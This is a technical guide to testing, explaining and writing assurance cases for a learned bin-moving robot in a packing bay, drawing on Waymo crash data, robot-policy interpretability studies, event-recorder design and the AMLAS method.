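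The team also warns that its absolute success rates depend heavily on how hard it made each task, and considers the differences between policies more informative. This makes published success rates hard to reuse for the packing bay, whose requirement is absolute. Results for robot hands are especially hard to reuse because success criteria vary and few models of hand have been tested. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 98 state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. Almost all the experiments used one of four models of hand.

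### Borrowing test results from another site

Suppose the robot at site A has dropped 3 bins in 1,000 moves, and another robot of the same model, with the same policy, has dropped 1 in 50 at site B. (These figures are illustrative.) To estimate the drop rate at B, the team could ignore A's results, count them fully or give them a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the team starts by treating every possible drop rate as equally likely, its estimate is

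(1 + x_B + w x_A) / (2 + n_B + w n_A),

where *x* is the number of drops and *n* the number of moves at each site. The 1 and the 2 come from the starting assumption. Statisticians call this way of discounting older data a power prior.

| Weight of A's results | Calculation | Estimated drop rate at B | 95% probability that the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 52 | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 / 152 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
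| 1 | 5 / 1,052 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The estimate without A's results is higher than the 2% testers observed at B because the starting assumption is that a 90% drop rate is as likely as a 1% rate, and 50 moves do little to outweigh it. None of the three calculations, even the one that treats the sites as identical, supports the required 95% confidence that the drop rate is below 0.5%.

A weight of 0.1 means ten moves at A provide as much information about B as one move at B. The weight is a judgement about how similar the sites are, and it cannot be calculated from these two sets of results. The team should write down its weight and reasons before testing at B, because anyone who has seen the results will know which weight makes the robot look good. It should also report how the estimate changes with the weight. Here, the estimate falls below 1% if the weight exceeds about 0.21, but below 0.5%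 only if it exceeds 0.87.

The 50 moves at B are too few to show whether its drop rate is similar to A's or different. If both sites had the same drop rate, at least one of the four drops would fall among B's 50 moves about 18% of the time. Even if B's true rate were 3%, ten times the rate observed at A, there would be a 22% chance of 50 moves without a drop.

Comparing the sites' conditions is often more informative. Suppose that 100 of the moves at A were of heavy bins, and that all three drops happened during those moves. If half the bins at B are heavy, the expected drop rate there is 1.5%, even though the robot handles each kind of bin as it did at A. Recalculating A's drop rate for B's mix of bins would account for this difference, but giving A's results less weight would not.

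A manufacturer with many installations can also test its weights on past data. For each site, it predicts the later drop rate from the first 50 moves there and the discounted results from the other sites, then checks which weight would have predicted best. This requires a fair number of sites, because you can learn almost nothing from two sites about how much a third might differ.

The team hardly needs evidence from other sites for the drop requirement, because 598 moves take only 12 hours of ordinary work. Such evidence is more useful for the hardware of the stop function, whose failures are too rare to count at any one site. But dust, heat or vibration at the new site could make the same parts fail more often.

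### Driverless cars in five cities

Driverless cars have the best-documented record of being introduced in new places. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and compares their crashes with those of human drivers. Its latest figures, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

Waymo calculates a human benchmark for each city from police records, adds an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This is like recalculating a drop rate for a different mix of bins. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. It covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts all crashes that a reasonable person would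 have reported to the police. Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS one exclude freeways.

| City | Waymo's miles to June 2026 (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Difference found by Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
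| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not included |

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies between cities by a factor of about 1.7, and the human benchmark by a factor of 3.4. Much of the variation in the percentages therefore comes from the human drivers. A packing company would have the same problem if it compared the bin robot with local staff. A robot that drops 1 bin in 200 would halve drops in a bay where people drop 1 in 100, and double them where people drop 1 in 400.

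The choice of benchmark also matters. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's figures, but the smallest of the three cities with substantial mileage in the independent study by Teoh and colleagues. Part of the reason is that Waymo's figures count injury crashes, while the independent study counts all reportable ones. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco, but their human rate there was 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. In Phoenix, the two human rates differ by a factor of about 1.5, roughly what the allowance for unreported crashes would produce. The larger gap in San Francisco is probably mainly due to Waymo's weighting by district, since Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area.

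Results from new cities are much less certain. Austin's crash rate of 3% above the human rate rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles (the distance given by Collision Repair Mag). That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 38 times the distance and are much better evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but at the human rate only about 1.9 such crashes would be expected over the distance driven there, and there would be a 15% chance of seeing none.

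Critics also point out that nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted involved an empty car, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by about as much as injuries. Streetsblog USA argues in *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) that average human driving is too low a standard, and notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference between cities. Waymo acknowledges that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

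In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that federal data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

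This caution seems right, because the record covers only the conditions that the cars have met. None of the five cities has much snow, so even 271 million miles provide little evidence about a snowy city. New conditions have also exposed new faults. In 2026, NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, listed a recall of Waymo's software because the cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA listed another recall because the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. The crash comparisons could not have revealed that fault, because they exclude freeways. In both cases, Waymo narrowed the operating context. The packing bay's team could do the same by banning a new bin type until the robot passes its tests.

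### A site acceptance test for the packing bay

A site acceptance test is a fixed set of tests on the installed machine in its own workplace, which it must pass before anyone may use it. The test for the bin robot could have four parts. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Part | Trials and conditions | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 20 stops from full speed with a 12 kg bin, in the arm positions where stopping takes longest | Every stop takes less than half a second |
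| Approaches | 60 approaches by a dummy, from every entrance, including crouching beside the shelf and reaching into it | The arm stops in time in all 60 |
| Ordinary moves | 950 moves with the bay's own mix of bins, in ten sessions across early and late shifts, with people walking through and the safety controller on | It drops at most one bin and completes at least 930 moves without help |
| Difficult moves | 20 moves in each of five conditions: the heaviest bins on the top row, 300 lux, a shelf 5 cm out of place, a badly askew bin, and a restart after an interrupted move | It drops no bins |

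The team should do the stopping and approach tests first, because nobody should walk through the bay until the robot has passed them. Sixty approaches without a miss rule out only a miss rate above about 1 in 20. The approach tests can reveal a scanner at the wrong height or a blind spot behind a pillar, but the claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours still depends on the design evidence.

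The 950 ordinary moves take about 19 hours. Both this test and the 598-move test give 95% confidence, but a good robot is more likely to pass this one because it allows one drop. If results differ noticeably between sessions, for instance because the robot performs worse on late shifts, the team should add sessions. Twenty difficult moves without a drop rule out only drop rates above about 14%, so this part is meant to find obvious weaknesses.

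The test plan should set the stopping rule before the test begins. The team stops at once if the arm fails to stop in time or carries a bin above a person. The team also stops at the second drop in the ordinary moves, because the robot can no longer pass. It never stops early to declare a pass, and never adds moves to turn a failure into a pass. After a failure, the team has to find and fix the cause, then repeat the whole part from zero. Each repeat gives an unreliable robot another chance to pass by luck. A robot whose drop rate is exactly 1 in 200 has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three, so the acceptance record should include every attempt.

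### Retesting after retraining

A new version of a policy can fail at things the old version did well. After Toyota's team trained its broad model further on turning a cup upside down, the model's success rate at that task in simulation was 33.5%, well below its rate before the extra training. In 89 of 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting position. The fault didn't appear when the team changed the simulated conditions, so a test in those conditions alone would have missed it. Under the changed conditions, the model did worse than a single-task policy at a different task, stacking plates from a rack.

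Regression testing checks whether something that used to work still does. For the bin robot, the team could keep a permanent set of starting arrangements, including every one that has caused a failure, and run the old and new versions from each. Suppose the old version completes 180 of 200 moves and the new one 183. The new version may have fixed 12 failures and introduced 9 others. If 7 of those 9 involve grey bins on the bottom row, the team has probably found a new weakness, even though the overall success rate has gone up.

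Splitting the results into many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The team should repeat the moves in any suspicious group before rejecting the new version. It should also include some new moves each time, because a developer who keeps seeing the same tests may choose versions that do well only on those.

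Huang and colleagues' error measure can help the team choose a version for physical testing, but it is less reliable for new tasks. Its rank correlation with simulated success was −0.88 when objects started outside the area covered in training, but −0.69 on tasks the policies had not trained on.

Combining results from different versions can hide a new fault. Suppose version 1.0 has dropped 200 bins in 100,000 moves, and version 1.1 has dropped 20 in its first 2,000. The combined drop rate is 0.22%, well within the limit, but the rate for version 1.1 is 1%. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases because dividing them would make the comparison less precise. This is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on crashes, but Waymo assesses each release separately when deciding whether it is safe.

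Waymo's school bus recall shows how much a single software release can matter. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Those dates suggest, but don't prove, that an update introduced the fault. A car can pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone, so crash rates may not reveal the problem.

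The fix for the fault needed its own evidence. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 recorded violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

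### When the robot keeps learning

Some robots learn from their work on site, for example by retraining on the moments when an operator took over. If the bin robot did this every night, it would start each morning with a policy that hadn't been through the acceptance test. The team couldn't repeat the drop test after each retraining, because the test takes 12 hours and the bay closes for only eight.

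Frequent updates also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a policy at the drop limit, a vendor that submits enough bad updates will eventually get one through. Small losses can accumulate too. If the drop rate starts at 0.1% and each monthly update adds another 0.1 percentage points, it will exceed the limit after five updates, even though no practical test would have detected any single increase. The team should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the acceptance test as well as with its immediate predecessor.

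If robots at ten sites learn separately, they soon have ten different policies. The manufacturer can no longer treat their results as evidence about one policy, and a fault at one site may not exist at the others.

As a compromise, the robot can collect data continuously but change its policy only in numbered releases, perhaps four a year. Each release goes through the regression tests and the 950 ordinary moves before it replaces the current one. The vendor can also restrict learning to a small part of the policy, such as how the robot adjusts its final grasp, so that its behaviour can change in fewer ways. The team should keep the previous release installed so that the shift leader can switch back within minutes if drops increase.

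## Showing operators, bystanders and investigators what the robot did and why

People near a robot need to know what it is doing, and after an accident, investigators need to find out what it did. Even a new release that passes every test can surprise packers who have learned how the robot moved under the old one. For example, if version 1.1 of the bin robot's policy approaches the top row from the left instead of the right, a packer who always waited on the left is now in the way.

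An operator has to predict the robot's next action well enough to know when to intervene. The review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* lists what the operator needs to know: what the robot is doing and why, what it will do next, when and why it fails, and how to correct its errors. An investigator has to reconstruct an event afterwards from records.

A bystander mainly needs to know whether the robot has detected them. A single light that turns on when the robot detects anyone could mislead people. If one packer stands near the arm while another crouches behind a stack of bins, the robot may detect only the first, but both will see the light. A ring of lights, each facing a different direction, would be clearer. The safety controller's scanners should control these lights, because a signal based on the policy's cameras could reassure someone whom the stop function had missed. An unlit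 light should mean "not detected", so that a broken one makes people more careful.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, the transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each group. Each level is a feature that an assessor can judge present or absent. The table summarises two of the scales as they apply to robots.

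| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
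| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, but the users' levels are not, so a manufacturer could provide users with a simulation instead of a written manual. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a buyer learns very little from a bare claim of compliance. Winfield and colleagues want manufacturers to state the level for each group.

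They also recommend explaining why a product does not need higher levels. In their example, an invented hospital cleaning robot stops at level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The bin robot's manufacturer could not give the second reason. Their levels for bystanders cover recognising the machine as a robot and knowing what data it collects, but not showing people that the robot has detected them, so the packing bay's team would have to add that requirement.

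### What people learn from a live display

Only an experiment can show an assessor whether a display helps people understand the robot; checking that the display exists is not enough. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested a display on a small tracked robot that searched a pen for people. The robot followed a plan with six priorities, including avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save its battery. The display showed the plan and highlighted the active parts.

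In the first experiment, 22 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 watched the same video with the display added. In the second, visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, 28 with the display off and 27 with it on. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know each person's group scored the answers from 0 to 6.

| Experiment | Average score without the display | Average score with it | Said they understood the robot's objective, without and with |
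|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.86 | 3.39 | 68% and 74% |
| Live robot | 1.89 | 3.52 | 50% and 89% |

The display helped, but people overestimated how much they understood. With the live robot, 89% of those who saw the display said they understood the robot's objective, although their average score was 59% of the maximum. One participant with a science or engineering degree suspected that the robot was about to throw something into a bucket.

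The experiments were small and used one simple robot. In Bristol, the researchers switched the display on and off for periods of the day instead of assigning visitors at random, and the visitors who saw it were on average eight years younger than those who did not. Nobody had to predict the robot's next move or decide when to stop it, as an operator must.

Speech can replace a screen when people are looking elsewhere. Wortham and Rogers found in *The Muttering Robot* that a robot that spoke its decisions improved understanding about as much as the visual display did. But Wortham reports in his doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, that a talking robot also made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood it. He suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

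Asking people which explanation they trust can also lead designers to the wrong choice. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that opened medicine bottles. The robot worked best when it combined knowledge of the steps with touch sensing from its gripper, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*. Edmonds and colleagues found that the explanations people trusted most did not necessarily come from the components that contributed most to this performance.

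The bay's team should therefore test whether packers can predict the robot's movements. It could pause videos of the arm at random moments and ask which way the arm will go next. To show with 95% confidence that at least nine out of ten packers can tell, the team would need 29 packers to answer one question each, all correctly. Some videos should show a move going wrong, to test whether packers would press the stop button in time. Packers' training should also cover what the robot can't do. In Robohub's *How to help humans understand robots*, the researcher Serena Booth points out that people need negative examples too. If the robot has no microphone, for instance, packers should watch the arm keep moving while somebody shouts at it to stop.

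### Why a learned policy is harder to explain

The robot in Bristol could display the reasons for its actions because its designers had written them as a list of priorities, and the highlighted priority was the one controlling the robot. A learned policy has no such list. Any explanation has to come from text or images that the policy generates along with its movements, or from another program that analyses the policy, and either kind can seem plausible but be wrong.

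*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes useful reasoning, which improves the robot's actions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose them. An explanation that matches the action may still be unfaithful, because the policy could have calculated the action in another way. Investigators learn more by changing the stated cause and checking whether the action changes. If a driving model changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason, and that explanation is faithful, the model should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the image.

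#### Written reasoning

Some vision-language-action models generate a few sentences of reasoning before each group of movements. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this text with what the robot did next. The model, DeepThinkVLA, controlled a simulated arm in household tasks. When the text described an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. The cases with little movement are hard to interpret, because the gripper may already have been in the right position or the arm may not yet have reached the object. But when the stated intention was to release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

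The researchers then replaced the text and ran the same 100 tasks again. The model succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. These differences could be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Changing the text altered many gripper commands, but not consistently in the direction the new text implied.

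Changing the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model in the same study, did change its driving. In one scene, it drove on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. Given substitute reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop. Automatically correcting the text during 300 difficult simulated drives reduced the share that had a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Written reasoning can therefore affect what a model does, but an operator can't assume that it will.

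Even when a model's explanations influence its actions, other factors may influence them too. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of explanations from an earlier and a later version of a driving model. The later version often planned better paths even when its explanations were no better or were worse.

Developers can check how much a model's written reasoning affects its actions by cutting the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test in which the model acts after only the first *i* steps of its reasoning, and the resulting action is compared with the one it takes after all the steps. If the distance between the two actions is close to zero, the remaining steps made little difference, even if an operator would find them convincing.

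#### Attention maps

Most current robot policies contain attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next stage of the calculation. Developers can draw these weights over the camera image as a heat map. A bright patch on a bin suggests that the policy is using the bin to decide how to move, but it does not show that hiding the bin would change the movement.

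Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measure the effect of hiding things directly. Their method blurs random parts of the image, calculates the policy's action for each blurred copy and compares it with the original action. The importance of a patch *i* is roughly

importance(i) = (1/n_i) Σ ‖a_k − a‖²,

where *a* is the original action, a_k is the action for blurred copy *k*, and the sum covers the n_i copies in which patch *i* was blurred.

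To compare the blurring method with attention maps, the researchers altered irrelevant parts of the images in three ways and checked whether the maps changed most when the robot's action did. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the blurring method and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. The blurring method did better, but it took 5.18 seconds per image, compared with 0.079 seconds for the policy to choose an action, so it is suitable for an inquiry but not for a live display.

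*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attention map can make a model seem to understand more than it does. In the OpenVLA model, attention peaked on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time. Yet hiding the background reduced the success rate, which suggests that the model also relied on the layout of the scene. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object, the robot often continued with the original task.

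Any such map should be compared with chance. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) hides the regions that a map marks as important, then hides random regions of the same size. If both have the same effect on the robot's actions, the map has not identified anything important.

A further test uses pairs of edits. In *PerturBot* (2026), one edit should leave the correct action unchanged and the other should change it by a known amount. If *R* is the policy's response to the first kind and *S* its response to the second, both between 0 and 1, the score is

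2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R)).

For the bin robot, testers could change the colour of the floor tape in one image and move the bin 10 cm in another. If, for illustration, *S* were 0.9 and *R* were 0.3, the score would be 0.79. A policy that ignored the image would score zero, because it would respond to neither edit.

#### Predicted paths

Some models also predict where the arm will go. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes one that estimates the depth of the scene, traces the arm's planned path across the image and then generates the motor commands. The path is probably the most useful of these explanations for an operator, who can quickly see whether it crosses the walkway. Testers can also check it easily by measuring how far the arm strays from it. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a similar gap between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its movements.

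Showing an accurate path doesn't explain why the policy chose it. The path can also become wrong if the safety controller stops the arm while the display still shows it moving. The bin robot's display should therefore show the path only after the safety controller has accepted it, and remove it as soon as a stop begins.

The safety controller can show the actual reason for its actions because engineers wrote its rules. If it stops the arm, the display can show "Stopped: person 1.4 m away". If the policy produces an odd grip, the display should show the measured grip position and omit any generated reason that has not passed tests like those above.

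### An event recorder for the packing bay

Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder essential in autonomous systems, but the draft standard specifies its functions only in general terms. The bin robot's recorder could store the following. (All the figures in the rest of this section are illustrative.)

| Record | Contents | Use in an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Camera images exactly as the policy received them, scanner distances, joint positions, gripper force | Show what the robot could have detected |
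| Software | Versions and settings of the policy and safety controller, and any random numbers the policy used | Run the same policy on the same inputs |
| Proposed commands | Every movement the policy requested | Separate a bad decision from a mechanical fault |
| Executed commands | What the motors received, and how the arm then moved | Reveal worn brakes or a delayed command |
| Overrides | The safety rule that applied, the measurement that triggered it, and the time | Check whether the robot stopped when it should have |
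| Operator actions | Starts, stops, resets, speed changes and cleared alarms | Show what people did before and after |
| Clock | One shared time for all devices, accurate to 10 milliseconds | Put events in the right order |

If the scanner's clock and the arm's clock differ by 100 milliseconds, the investigator's estimate of the distance between a packer and the arm could be wrong by 26 cm, which is more than the margin in the stopping distance. If the clocks differ by only 10 milliseconds, the estimate could be wrong by less than 3 cm.

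Two cameras that each produce ten uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel images a second generate about 18 megabytes a second, or 1 terabyte in a 16-hour day. Compressed video would be much smaller, but compression changes the pixels, so the policy might respond differently in a replay. Instead of storing every image, the recorder can keep the last ten minutes, which takes 11 gigabytes, and permanently save the 60 seconds before and 30 seconds after each stop, alarm or drop. With 60 such events a day, the saved images take up about 100 gigabytes.

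Automatic saving will miss an event that the robot failed to detect. If the arm swings past a hand that no sensor registered, nothing triggers the recorder, and ten minutes later the images are gone. The bay therefore needs a button that lets any packer save the previous ten minutes.

The recorder should have its own battery and only a one-way connection from the safety controller, so that a fault in the recorder can't delay a stop. It should send a digital fingerprint of each file to a computer outside the operator's control, so that investigators can detect any later change to the file.

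The team might keep saved events for 90 days and the much smaller logs of positions, commands and overrides for two years. After an injury, the team keeps everything relevant until the inquiry and any court case have ended. Local law on accident records and on monitoring workers may require different periods.

#### The cost to workers' privacy

The hospital cleaning robot imagined by Winfield and colleagues records no personal data. The bin robot has to record some if investigators need to see whether a packer was crouching or reaching into the shelf. Its cameras film the same few people all day, and a manager could use the images to time their breaks or compare their speed. Packers who expect this have a reason to cover the camera or avoid the save button, and the team would then lose reports of near misses.

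The short buffer helps because most images disappear within ten minutes. The recorder can also leave out sound, and the operator can agree in writing not to use recordings for discipline or performance reviews. Opening a saved event could require both a safety engineer and someone the packers have chosen, with a record of who watched it and why. Engineers can do most of their work on copies with blurred faces, but the original must stay available under seal because blurring, like compression, changes the policy's input.

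### From what happened to why

Suppose the robot drops a full bin beside a packer's foot, and the recorder contains this sequence.

| Seconds before the bin landed | Record |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | The scanner measures a person 1.48 m from the arm |
| 1.0 | The safety controller overrides the policy and starts braking |
| 0.8 | The bin begins to slide in the gripper |
| 0.7 | The arm comes to a standstill |
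| 0.5 | The bin leaves the gripper, which has received no command to open |

These records let the investigators rule out two causes they might otherwise have blamed. The policy did not open the gripper, and the safety controller stopped the arm in time, within 0.4 seconds. The records suggest that the sudden stop pulled the bin out of the grip. But the robot had made hundreds of similar stops without dropping anything, so the investigators still have to explain why this one was different. The pads may have worn down, the load may have been uneven, or the policy may have gripped the bin badly.

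The recorded joint positions show that the robot held the bin 4 cm off centre. To find out whether this mattered, the investigators can repeat the stop with the same bin and pads in an empty bay. If the bin slips in 9 of 20 stops with the off-centre grip and in none of 20 with a centred one, the grip was very probably part of the cause.

They then have to ask why the policy chose that grip. Level 4 of the investigators' scale calls for a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. The robot can log the safety controller's reasons, but a learned policy has no equivalent. A manufacturer could store the policy's written reasoning and claim to meet level 4, but if that text is as unreliable as DeepThinkVLA's, it could mislead the inquiry.

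A replay is better evidence because the investigators can run the same version of the policy on the recorded images and change one thing at a time. Suppose there was a bright reflection on the bin's handle. If removing it from the images moves the grip to the centre, and equally large edits elsewhere do not, the reflection probably caused the off-centre grip. An edited image can be unfamiliar to the policy, so the investigators should also recreate the reflection in the bay with a real lamp.

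If the reflection came from a lamp that someone moved without repeating the tests, the recorder will not show that decision. The investigators will have to look for it in the maintenance records and ask the people who work there.

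## Writing the assurance case

By the time the bin robot passes its site acceptance test, the team has a hazard analysis, test records, proofs, failure-rate calculations and a log of every change. A reader could not tell from these alone whether they justify using the robot. In an assurance case, the team states its claims about the robot, explains why this evidence supports each one, and acknowledges what remains uncertain.

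A safety case is an assurance case about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Some writers want a single case to cover more than safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) considers safety alongside privacy and equity. In the packing bay, such a case would include the burden on packers of being filmed by the event recorder.

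### The parts of a case

Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence. The examples here come from the drop requirement, and their results are illustrative.

| Part | Symbol in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | The robot drops fewer than 1 bin in 200 moves |
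| Context | Box with rounded ends | Version 1.0 of the policy, in the bay's written operating context |
| Argument | Parallelogram | A robot at the limit would pass this test only 5% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is lower |
| Evidence | Circle | 950 moves with one drop |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The test bins resemble those packed during the rest of the year |
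| Doubt | Small black square, linked to a separate argument about confidence | Moves in the same session may share a cause of failure |

Writers are most likely to leave out the argument, which *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case that uses evidence alone to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Similarly, if the bin robot made its 950 moves in May, they support a claim about December only with an argument that the bins, the light and the packers will be much the same then.

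Doubts come in several kinds, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes four:

- Logical doubt: all the smaller claims could be true and the main one false, for instance because none of them covers bins with leaking batteries.
- Doubt about the evidence: there may be too little of it, or the records may be unreliable.
- Doubt about a step that is valid on paper but wrong in this setting, such as multiplying two sensors' miss rates when both can miss the same packer.
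- Doubt about the surroundings, which may change in ways the team does not control.

### A case for the bin robot

The team would like to claim that the robot, with version 1.0 of its policy, is acceptably safe and reliable for moving bins in this bay while people walk past, crouch and reach into the shelf. It divides this into five subclaims. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main doubt |
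|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the team has found the important ones, and a requirement covers each | Records from several weeks in the bay, hazard analysis, review by packers | Hazards nobody thought of |
| Drops: fewer than 1 bin in 200 moves | 950 moves with one drop; 100 difficult moves with none | Worn gripper pads |
| Stopping: once a scanner or detector reports a person within 1.5 metres, the arm stops within half a second | Calculated rate of 0.1 dangerous hardware failures per million hours; proof of the stop logic; 20 measured stops | Worn brakes |
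| Detection: the sensors report anyone who comes that close | 60 approaches by a dummy without a miss, 12 of them reaching into the shelf | Hands between bins |
| Change: the robot stays safe when conditions leave the operating context or somebody alters the machine | Light meter, runtime monitor, rules for pausing, regression tests | Changes that nobody notices |

The evidence for detection is too weak. At the shelf, the robot relies on a learned detector to tell hands from bins. Someone reaches in about once every 80 working hours, or 12,500 times in a million hours. If every missed hand counts as a dangerous failure, the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 12,500 to keep the stop function within its limit. Twelve staged reaches without a miss rule out only miss rates above 22%. Supporting the claim would take about 37,000 reaches without a miss, and they would have to resemble how packers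 reach in.

Even strong evidence for the other four subclaims can't make up for this, so the team has to narrow the main claim. It could defend the claim that the robot is acceptably safe and reliable while people walk through the bay, provided that nobody is in front of the shelf when the arm is working there.

To enforce that condition, the team could mount a laser scanner near the floor in front of the shelf and stop the robot's arm if the scanner detects anything except the robot's own wheels. This doesn't require a learned detector. But the scanner would detect only a person's legs, so the clear zone has to allow for the reach of an outstretched arm, which in the earlier calculation meant a zone of at least 1.74 metres.

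The narrower claim has its own drawbacks. The robot now stops whenever somebody restocks the shelf, so it moves fewer bins. It also stops suddenly more often with a bin in its gripper, so the team has to repeat the drop test under the new arrangement. The team also has to include the scanner in the failure-rate calculation. If the operator later wants to restore the wider claim, the team knows what evidence is missing.

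### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for components like the shelf detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS using a hypothetical detector that finds stop signs for a driverless car.

| Stage | Work | Stop-sign example |
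|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into quantities that developers can measure | An average precision score of at least 0.90, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage |
| 3. Data | Check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove signs not used in Britain from images taken in Germany; add artificial images of heavy rain |
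| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them and record the reasons for each choice | Choose the best compromise between missed signs and false ones |
| 5. Verification | Have people outside the development team test the model on new, harder data, with formal verification where possible | Increase the fog until the detector fails, then compare that level with real fog |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the real system and plan how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to fit the car's computer |

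Each stage produces one part of the argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a result is bad. This can happen even after the system is in use. When researchers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they found during deployment that the system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. This was a new hazard, so they had to revisit their hazard analysis.

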